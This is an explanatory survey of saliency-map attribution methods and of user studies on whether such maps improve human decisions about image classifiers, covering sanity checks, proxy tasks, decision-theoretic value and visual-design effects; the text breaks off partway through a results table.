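# Whether people can make correct decisions from saliency maps

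## Saliency maps and how to measure the decisions people make from them

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, is a picture that shows how important each part of an input is to a machine learning model's output, according to an attribution method. An attribution method is a procedure that computes such a map from a model and an input. The input is usually an image, and the map is usually laid over it in colour, red or bright where the method assigns high importance.

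Most of the models in question are image classifiers, which compute a score for every label they have learned (for example, 1,000 labels including "gazelle" and "fireboat") and predict the label with the highest score. The classifier is nearly always a neural network, which computes these scores using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it labelled a particular photograph "gazelle". A saliency map gives a partial explanation that anyone can look at. Its inventors hoped that people would act on it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) imagined a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to the network's recommendation and can then compensate for the network's weaknesses.

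Whether people decide better with a saliency map is an empirical question. The answer may vary with the decision, since accepting a model's prediction differs from predicting its next output or diagnosing a patient. It also depends on what decisions made with the map are compared against.

### Four attribution methods

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a classifier gives to class $c$ on image $x$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a simpler case. If the score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel mattered. A neural network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the gradient of the score:

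$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A large entry means that a tiny change to its pixel would change the score a lot. Colour images have three entries per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three.

Plain gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the static is meaningless, because the gradient can swing sharply between two images that no human eye can tell apart. Their method makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise $\varepsilon_j$ to each, and averages the resulting gradient maps:

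$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range of pixel values gave the best pictures in the tests, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with a different weakness. A score can level off. Take a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ made all the difference. Integrated Gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image. With $F$ for the network's output, pixel $i$ receives

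$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so it averages one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the values of all pixels sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero importance however the network uses it, because it does not differ from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same side effect in methods that multiply gradients by pixel values. The map will never mark a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

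Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leaves the pixels alone and works on a late layer of the network. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images when these methods appeared, hold at that stage a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern such as a part of an object. Grad-CAM first gives every grid a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the grid's $Z$ cells, and then adds up the weighted grids:

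$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to keep only the evidence in favour of the class, because without it the maps sometimes marked other objects too. In the networks they used, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph to produce the familiar blurry heatmap.

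Turning any of these numbers into colours requires further choices, and Smilkov and colleagues found that these choices can greatly change a viewer's impression. A designer can give negative values their own colour or use absolute values. A few extreme values can leave the rest of the map almost black unless the designer caps them. An experiment with saliency maps therefore tests an attribution method together with one way of drawing its output.

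### What a map leaves out

All four methods give each location a number that measures how strongly that location influences the score. The number doesn't show which property of the location has that influence. A red blob over a dog's head could come from a network that responds to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour brown. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what", and traces failures of attribution methods to it, because viewers have to guess what the model responds to at the marked location and can guess wrong.

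A saliency map also doesn't show how the inputs combine to produce the output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Integrated Gradients, does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. In one of their examples, the output is the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the actual input. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input equal to 1. An older method from the economics of cost sharing, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. They call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". A reader could not work out from either division of credit that the output is the smaller of the two numbers.

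Saliency maps highlight parts of an image, so they can't single out general attributes such as colour and background, and this affects what people notice. The user study in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) recorded which features participants mentioned as important to a classifier. Participants who saw maps mentioned legs, tails, bellies and outlines much more often than those who saw none, who mentioned colour and background more. The study suggests that maps may prime people to give too little weight to general attributes even when the model relies on them.

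### Liked, faithful, useful

Studies of saliency maps can measure whether people like a map, whether it is faithful (meaning it reflects what the model actually used), or whether it improves people's decisions. Researchers have often measured one of these and drawn conclusions about another.

Early work relied on the appearance of saliency maps for lack of a better measure. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth (an independently known right answer to score a map against), so they looked through 200 images and judged the maps partly by visual coherence, meaning whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. But if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water, and that map would look poor by this standard.

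Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows what an ordinary model used to make its prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model and artefacts from altering the images. One way to avoid this problem is to build a model with a known fault. Birchfield (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, with a network that learned to tell cats from automobiles on photographs in which every automobile, and no cat, had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it, so it had learned to use the square. On marked images, the peak of the plain gradient map fell inside the square 96% of the time, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map always did. For a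 network trained on photographs without the square, neither peak ever fell there.

Both methods look fairly faithful by this test, but that does not show that a person could use them. For the faulty network, Grad-CAM still peaked in the corner on 92% of clean images, which have nothing unusual there. Birchfield knew about the square and could read this as evidence of the shortcut, but someone who did not know about it would see a highlighted patch of sky or road and have to work out what it meant.

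A map can therefore be faithful or popular without helping people. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of user studies, Müller (2024) concludes that neither automated quality scores nor people's ratings of maps reliably indicate how well people perform with them.

### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

Müller sorts the tasks in these studies by where they direct a person's attention. In an AI-focused task, people answer questions about the model, such as what it will predict, whether its current prediction is right, or whether it has a fault. In an image-focused task, they answer questions about the image, such as which species of bird it shows or whether a tumour is present. Researchers interested in image-focused decisions have often used an AI-focused task instead because it is cheaper. An AI-focused task used this way is called a proxy task.

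In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the substitution is safe. The same measurement question applies to saliency maps, although the study used other kinds of explanation. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. It explained its judgments with either four other plates that it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI's mistakes were visible in both kinds of explanation. For example, if it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries, the example plates would show fries.

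In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They got 64% right with either kind of explanation. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed example plates (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), and 62% said they would rather work with that version.

In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, with or without help. The preference reversed, with 63% of those who saw explanations preferring the ingredient lists to the examples. They also rated the lists higher for trust (3.68 against 3.44). But when the AI was wrong, people reached the correct answer only 48% of the time with lists, compared with 63% with examples. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with lists (81% correct) and examples (78%).

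The proxy task's ratings happened to favour the example plates, which turned out to protect better against errors. Its seemingly objective accuracy scores showed no difference between the two explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when they judge a plate of food, they can glance at the recommendation and skip the explanation. A third, much smaller study fits that account. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example plates, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them attend to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed, but such a small sample of mostly graduate students isn't enough to confirm that.

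AI-focused tasks are still useful. Müller points out that developers and people who check the safety of a vision system have to judge the model itself. Their real decision is whether it has a fault. The food experiments are evidence against assuming that a result from one sort of task holds for the other.

### The parts of a decision test

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to define what a test of an explanation must specify. It must specify the actions a person can take and the possible states of the world. One of these states is the ground truth, but the person doesn't know which one when deciding. The test also needs a payoff function, which assigns a number to each pairing of an action with a state, and a probability distribution, which describes how likely each state is beforehand.

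The running example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a needless biopsy, and a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1 for no biopsy, whether or not the patient has the disease. If the doctor puts the probability of disease at $p$, the expected payoff of a biopsy is $p$, so the biopsy is the better choice exactly when $p$ exceeds ε. If ε is 0.5 and a heatmap raises the doctor's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, the doctor is more confident but orders the biopsy either way, so the heatmap has no value for this decision.

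The value of a map is then a difference between two averages:

$$\text{value of the map} = \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff with the map}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff without the map}]$$

Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as how much seeing it improves people's decisions. An experimenter can estimate it by randomly assigning people to see the map or not, and it is negative if the map makes their decisions worse. Guo and colleagues also prove that the value is always zero for an ideal reasoner. An explanation is a function of the input and the model's prediction, so a reasoner who already has both, and knows how inputs, predictions and true answers are related, learns nothing from it. Any benefit must therefore come from people falling short of that ideal, for instance when a map draws attention to something a person would have missed. The formula for an attribution method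 can't establish that this happens, so researchers have to test it experimentally.

The natural baseline for measuring a saliency map's effect is the same task with the model's prediction but no map. In the food study, people with recommendations and explanations got 74% right, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those who worked alone. The whole system therefore seems to add 28 points and the explanations only 6 of those, though the two baseline groups had just 18 and 19 members. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%. Some studies of saliency maps have compared performance only with random guessing, which is even easier to beat than people working alone.

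Control maps help test whether the content of a saliency map improves people's decisions. A random map looks like a real one but marks arbitrary places. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with some of the words highlighted. Highlights from a real attribution method raised accuracy by 0.10 over the same task without an explanation (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13). Random highlights raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from having highlights at all, and without the random condition, researchers would have credited the attribution method with the whole 0.10. The exact share of the gain due to highlighting alone is uncertain because the intervals overlap and the highlights marked words rather than pixels.

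The experimenter draws an oracle map from the ground truth, so it marks exactly what a perfect attribution method would mark. If people do no better with an oracle map than with no map, improving the attribution method is unlikely to help them with that task.

### Revealing the prediction first and the explanation second

Researchers can isolate what an explanation adds either by comparing separate groups or, within a single person, by staged reveal. In staged reveal, the participant answers alone, then sees the model's prediction and may revise, then sees the explanation and may revise again. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 27 master's students. They solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel in a grid of figures from eight candidates, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at every stage.

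| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points and barely changed their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, so a researcher who measured only confidence would have counted the explanations a success. Explanations also did not help on the puzzles that the AI got wrong, where people most needed help. Accuracy on those puzzles was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

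This result is tentative. The sample is small, and the table pools two kinds of explanation, heatmaps in one block of puzzles and paragraphs from a language model in the other. The heatmaps came from an occlusion method, which blacks out one small patch at a time and records how much the model's score changes. Everyone also saw the puzzle again in the third stage, and no group saw it again without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may come from looking again.

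Staged reveal makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which few real settings require. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did best when they had to answer first, so the procedure may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Cohen and colleagues ran a follow-up with separate groups of 20 people. People working alone solved 24.6% of a harder set of puzzles, while groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The follow-up found no significant difference between people who saw only the model's prediction and those who also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or the model's probabilities for each answer.

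### Accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones

Many of the decisions in this field come down to accepting or rejecting a prediction, and for these a short formula shows how a map can help with one model and do harm with another. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy. Let $h$ be the rate at which a person accepts its right predictions and $f$ the rate at which the same person accepts its wrong ones. A high $f$ is over-reliance. The person decides correctly by accepting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one, so

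$$\text{accuracy} = a \cdot h + (1-a)(1-f)$$

Suppose people accept 85% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones without a saliency map, and 95% and 70% with one. These numbers are invented, but experiments have repeatedly found that people accept more predictions, both right and wrong, when they see a map.

| | $h$ | $f$ | Accuracy when $a$ = 0.8 | Accuracy when $a$ = 0.5 | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
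| Without a map | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 1.29 |
| With a map | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.625 | 1.12 |

The map seems to help a little with the better model, but it lowers accuracy by ten points with the worse one. People respond to right predictions the same way in both columns, and likewise to wrong ones, so the difference comes only from the mix of predictions. The map adds 0.10 to $h$ and 0.30 to $f$, so it changes accuracy by $0.10a - 0.30(1-a)$, which is positive when $a$ is above 0.75 and negative when it is below. This assumes that $h$ and $f$ don't change as the model gets worse, though real people might grow warier. Two experimenters could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same map if one tests with a model that is right 80% of the time and the other tests with an even split of right and wrong predictions.

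The last column comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The idea is that every prediction leaves the viewer with some impression of how right it seems. Right predictions leave stronger impressions on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the viewer accepts whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the discrimination

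$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Without the map this is 1.04 − (−0.25), or about 1.29. With the map it is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.12. Model accuracy does not enter the calculation, so the fall from 1.29 to 1.12 is the same in both cases. People with the map are somewhat worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, even where their accuracy goes up.

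Their accuracy at $a = 0.8$ rose because they lowered their threshold for accepting predictions, which people can do without a map. If they kept their original discrimination of 1.29 and lowered the threshold until they accepted 95% of the right predictions, they would accept about 64% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy would be 0.83. Telling them "this model is usually right" might help them more than the map does.

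Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, while a payoff function can weight them differently. Suppose that accepting a wrong prediction carries a loss of 5 and rejecting a right one carries a loss of 1. At $a = 0.8$, the map then raises the average loss per decision from 0.52 to 0.74, even though it raises accuracy by two points.

When there are more than two possible answers, the formula has to change, because a person can reject a wrong answer and still not find the right one. $1-f$ is replaced by the error recovery rate, which Cohen and colleagues report as the share of the AI's mistakes for which the person found the correct solution. Their AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. The group that saw its probabilities agreed with 75.8% of its right answers and found the correct solution for 37.5% of the puzzles it got wrong. The formula then gives 0.6 × 0.758 + 0.4 × 0.375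 = 0.605, which matches the group's measured accuracy, compared with 0.60 if they had accepted every answer.

The same arithmetic shows that overall accuracy hides a difference between the two explanations in the food experiment. With ingredient lists, $h$ was 0.81 and $f$ was 0.52; with example plates, they were 0.78 and 0.37. At the AI's accuracy of 0.75, these rates give nearly equal overall accuracies of 0.73 and 0.74. But discrimination, roughly estimated from these group averages, was 0.83 with the lists and 1.10 with the examples. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same rates would have given overall accuracies six points apart.

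## Picture or caption: judging a map with nothing to compare it with

One simple use of a saliency map is to judge which of two features in an image mattered more to the model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can do this. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the data, every caption correctly named what was in the photograph. In other versions, they replaced some captions with random words such as "rabbit". At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

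A network trained on reliable captions could learn to recognise cabs, the word "cab", or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network's accuracy would stay high if it had been using the picture and fall if it had been relying on the caption. This gave them an approximate ground truth for what each network used. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, even the one trained on captions that were always right. For cucumbers, some relied more on the caption and some on the picture.

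Fifty workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged saliency maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and attribution method. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

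The workers picked out the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings either showed no significant difference between picture and caption or favoured the wrong one. From the cab maps, they judged the caption more important for the network trained on reliable captions, but saw no difference for the network trained on random captions, even though reading those captions could not help that network. They were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

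Whenever the maps from one attribution method led workers to the right feature, the maps from the other did not. Neither method was consistently better, so choosing between them would not have solved the problem.

The experiment had no baseline without maps, so it can't show whether the maps made people's guesses better or worse than the photographs alone would have. But people with useful information should beat chance, and these workers barely did. The question may have been part of the problem. A caption is a thin strip and a cab can fill the frame, so a worker has to compare a few bright letters with a large, dimmer car, without knowing whether to judge by peak or total brightness. The workers also never saw maps from a network that relied on captions next to maps from one that didn't, which might have shown them what to look for.

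### Two cats, one with brighter ears

Kim and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the saliency maps of two cat photographs. The ears are brighter in one map than in the other, but it is hard to tell from this how important ears are to the prediction "cat".

The two maps give almost no evidence about that. The ears may not even have mattered more in the photograph whose map shows them brighter, because software usually rescales every map before drawing it, so that the largest value gets the brightest colour. Suppose the ears have a value of 2 in the first map, where nothing is higher, and 4 in the second, where the whiskers have 8. After rescaling, the ears are at full brightness in the first map and half brightness in the second, although their original value was twice as high in the second. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) rescaled their maps this way in *Sanity Checks for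 Saliency Maps* and note what this hides. The values from Integrated Gradients add up to a change in the model's output, but viewers usually can't read that change from the picture.

Even with the original values, a viewer would know only about two photographs. To say something about cats in general, the viewer would have to go through many maps and count how often the ears stood out.

TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, computes a tally of this kind for a concept that the user chooses, such as "striped". The user collects example images of the concept and a set of random images. The method runs both sets through the network, records the activity in one layer, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets. The direction that best separates them, $v_C$, stands for the concept. For each image $x$ of a class $k$, TCAV then computes whether a small step in that direction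 would raise the class score $h_k$, given the layer's activity $f(x)$:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive. Any set of images yields a direction, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

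In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely followed the ground truth. For cucumbers, the score for the picture rose with the noise level, and so did the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. The information could therefore be extracted from the networks. But the workers judged only saliency maps, so the experiment does not show that people would make better decisions with TCAV scores.

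### Why a single map is neither good nor bad

A map that neatly marks a bird may come from a network that recognises birds, or from an attribution method that traces the outlines in any photograph. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. The edge detector also marked features that seemed relevant to the prediction, so a viewer who expects an explanation could easily mistake its output for one.

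A bad-looking map is just as ambiguous, because it may be a faithful picture of a bad model. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) gives an example with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In a painting of the crucifixion by Antonello da Messina, a thief hangs on each side of Christ. For the word "thief", two attribution methods marked both men weakly, and a third marked only the feet of one. Schneider's explanation is that CLIP has not learned a stable visual concept of a thief, in which case no attribution method could find one. Automatic scores have the same problem. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) cites a criticism of localisation scores, which measure how much of a map falls on the object, that a low score could result from an error in either the map or the model.

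To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The researcher can run the same image through a network with random weights or one trained for a different task. Another option is to compare the maps for two different classes, a comparison that later experiments showed to people. The researcher can also build a task in which the right map is known in advance.

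### The same image on a randomised network

Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for an image using a trained network. They then erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, computed the map for the same image again, and compared the two. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

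Adebayo and colleagues ran their largest test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They randomised the network's weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working towards the input. Plain gradient maps changed, and the researchers count Grad-CAM as passing too. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp maps that resemble line drawings. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM together, failed in the same way.

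After several steps of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients map, and the ranking of the pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled. With signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone looking at a map drawn in absolute values would have had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong with the network.

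In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. On a handwritten 0, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit, and the Integrated Gradients map clearly showed the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

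The object's shape remains visible in the map for different reasons in different methods. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so black pixels always get a score of zero. The handwritten digits here have black backgrounds, so only the digit can appear in the map, whatever the network does.

Gradient-based maps can also trace edges without any such multiplication, and Adebayo and colleagues show how in a tiny network. It slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up the rest. Let $a$ be 1 wherever the response is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel $p$ is then

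$$g_p = \sum_{d} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions of the filter, from one step up and left of the pixel to one step down and right.

In a uniform patch of sky, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it, so the outline appears in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they prove it only for this network.

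### Objections to the randomisation test

A method that fails the test isn't necessarily useless, and one that passes isn't necessarily good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Researchers often measure how much a map has changed with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$ it is

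$$\ell(A,B)\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where $\ell(A,B)$ compares the average values of the two patches, cov is their covariance, var the variance of each, and $c$ a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the index. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Binder and colleagues think this partly explains why noisy gradient maps do so well.

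They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so the lake should be dark in the map both before and after randomisation. In one experiment they kept the lower part of a network and randomised the rest. The outline of a fish and the features of a face remained visible in the maps, while the lake and the grass remained unimportant.

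Comparing the methods by hiding parts of the image and watching the model's output gave a very different ranking. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Hiding parts of an image creates unnatural inputs, so this result doesn't settle which method is best, but it does show that two reasonable tests of the same maps can disagree.

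Researchers still use the randomisation test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that maps from a new type of image classifier changed a great deal after randomisation, and took this as evidence that the maps show what the model sees. By Binder and colleagues' argument, maps of random noise would also have changed a great deal. The test gives better grounds for doubting a map that doesn't change than for trusting one that does.

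*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) questions whether getting similar maps from a trained network and a random one shows that a saliency method is faulty. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good map of the trained network should mark the digit, and a map of the random network may well mark it too. The two maps may therefore be similar because there is nothing else to mark.

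In one study, researchers built tasks in which different networks should use different parts of the same image. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, which they could do only by using the relevant object. In the examples shown, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

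The same pattern appeared with pairs of photographs placed together, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Maps from a network trained on this task marked the espresso, while maps from a random network and from one without this training marked both halves.

Guided Backpropagation can thus reveal differences between networks that the original test missed. Yona and Greenfeld rely on visual examples and cover only two methods, so they have not shown that it does so reliably. Unlike a typical user, they also knew the right map, because they had built the task, and could compare two networks' maps side by side. A highlight on the baboon is easy to interpret if you know that the network should use the espresso. In ordinary use, that highlight could come from a flaw in the attribution method or the network, or it could mean that the baboon is useful for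 the prediction.

### The comparison that viewers make anyway

People who see a single map may still compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) express this idea as a formula in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. In their account, people start out expecting the model to classify an image as they would, then judge how closely the map resembles the regions they would have marked to justify each possible label.

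Suppose there are two possible labels, $c$ and $c'$. Let $s_c$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the map and the regions people would mark for $c$. The account then amounts to

$$\frac{P(c \mid \text{map})}{P(c' \mid \text{map})} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c')}\; e^{\lambda\,(s_c - s_{c'})}$$

where $P(c)$ is how likely people think the model is to predict $c$ before they see the map, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the map moves them. For example, a photograph contains a toaster and a quill, and people think there is a 73% chance that the model says "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the regions they would mark for the toaster and 0.7 to those for the quill. If $\lambda$ is 5, the odds fall from 2.7 to about 0.37, and the chance of "toaster" falls to 27%. (Apart from the choice of objects, these numbers are invented.)

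Yang and colleagues tested the account on 89 images, of which the model had misclassified 59. For each image, participants saw the true label and an alternative, and chose which one they thought the model had given. Of these participants, 46 saw saliency maps and 41 did not. Other participants, 65 for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives, outlined the regions they thought mattered for a label. Yang and colleagues used these outlines to calculate the similarities in the formula.

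In 73% of cases, people without maps expected the model to give the true label, although it had done so for only a third of these images. This fits the idea that they expected it to label the images as they would. Maps raised the rate of correct predictions by about 14 percentage points on images that the model got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points on images that it got right, a drop small enough to be chance. On 33 of the 89 images, people did worse with the map than without it.

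The average gain of 8 points depends heavily on the large share of mistakes in the test. If the same two effects held for a model that was right 80% of the time, the gain would be 0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 3, or less than half a point. Above about 82% accuracy, the gain would become a loss. Yang and colleagues did not test a mix with so few mistakes, and people might respond differently to a model that is rarely wrong.

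The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers, image by image. Part of that agreement arises because the formula uses the answers of the group without maps as its starting beliefs, $P(c)$. But it also predicted the answers significantly better than $P(c)$ alone, so the comparison with people's own drawings helps explain how they read maps.

The formula has two uncomfortable consequences that the study did not test directly. First, it does not include faithfulness. A map that merely traces the outline of a bird resembles what people would draw for "bird", so it should persuade them that the model predicts "bird", even if the network's weights are random. Second, a map should have little effect when people would mark the same region for both labels, as they might for two breeds of dog, because the exponent is then close to zero however good the map is.

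In Schneider's study of paintings, thirty-three people marked the parts of a painting that belonged to a given concept, then ranked seven saliency maps by how well they matched those marks. They largely agreed on concrete things. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for a snake. It was low for "lustful" and for a sphinx.

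People's own marks can also be wrong. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked two other women as the Virgin Mary. Someone who made that mistake and then saw a map that marked only Mary would have reason to rank it lower. A close match with a viewer's expectations is therefore weak evidence of a map's quality, especially when the viewer knows little about the subject.

### How the drawing changes the judgement

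A map's visual style also affects these comparisons. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted an object outlined in the photograph. A third saw the maps as heatmaps, a third as contour lines, and a third as masks, which show only the regions above some threshold.

In early trials, people saw one map at a time, and their answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the design so that each screen showed nine versions of the same map, drawn with different settings, and people selected all the versions that fitted. They mention the early trials only briefly and give no numbers, but the trials suggest that people who see a map with no comparison on the screen compare it with whatever they saw last.

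In the main study, people were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted 3.6 of the nine versions on average when the map spilled well beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered only a small part of it. For the maps that spilled over, the drawing style made a large difference:

| Drawing style | Versions accepted, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Contour lines | 4.2 |
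| Heatmap | 3.9 |
| Mask | 2.6 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people with heatmaps and contours used the extra detail to dismiss the fainter regions, which a mask shows the same way as the strong ones. That may be sensible when judging whether a map fits an object, but it is riskier when judging what the model used, because the regions that spill outside the object could be background the model relies on. Participants judged only fit, so the study doesn't show whether people's decisions about a model would suffer.

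### What people's ratings can establish

A single map is hard to judge, so it would be useful if people could say which kind helps them. Kares and colleagues compared people's ratings of how helpful the maps were with their performance and with automatic scores. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from one of three methods, which were Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, which alters parts of an image and records how the output changes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images of a class with their maps, estimated how often the model classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six more images it would get right.

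| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Error in estimated model accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
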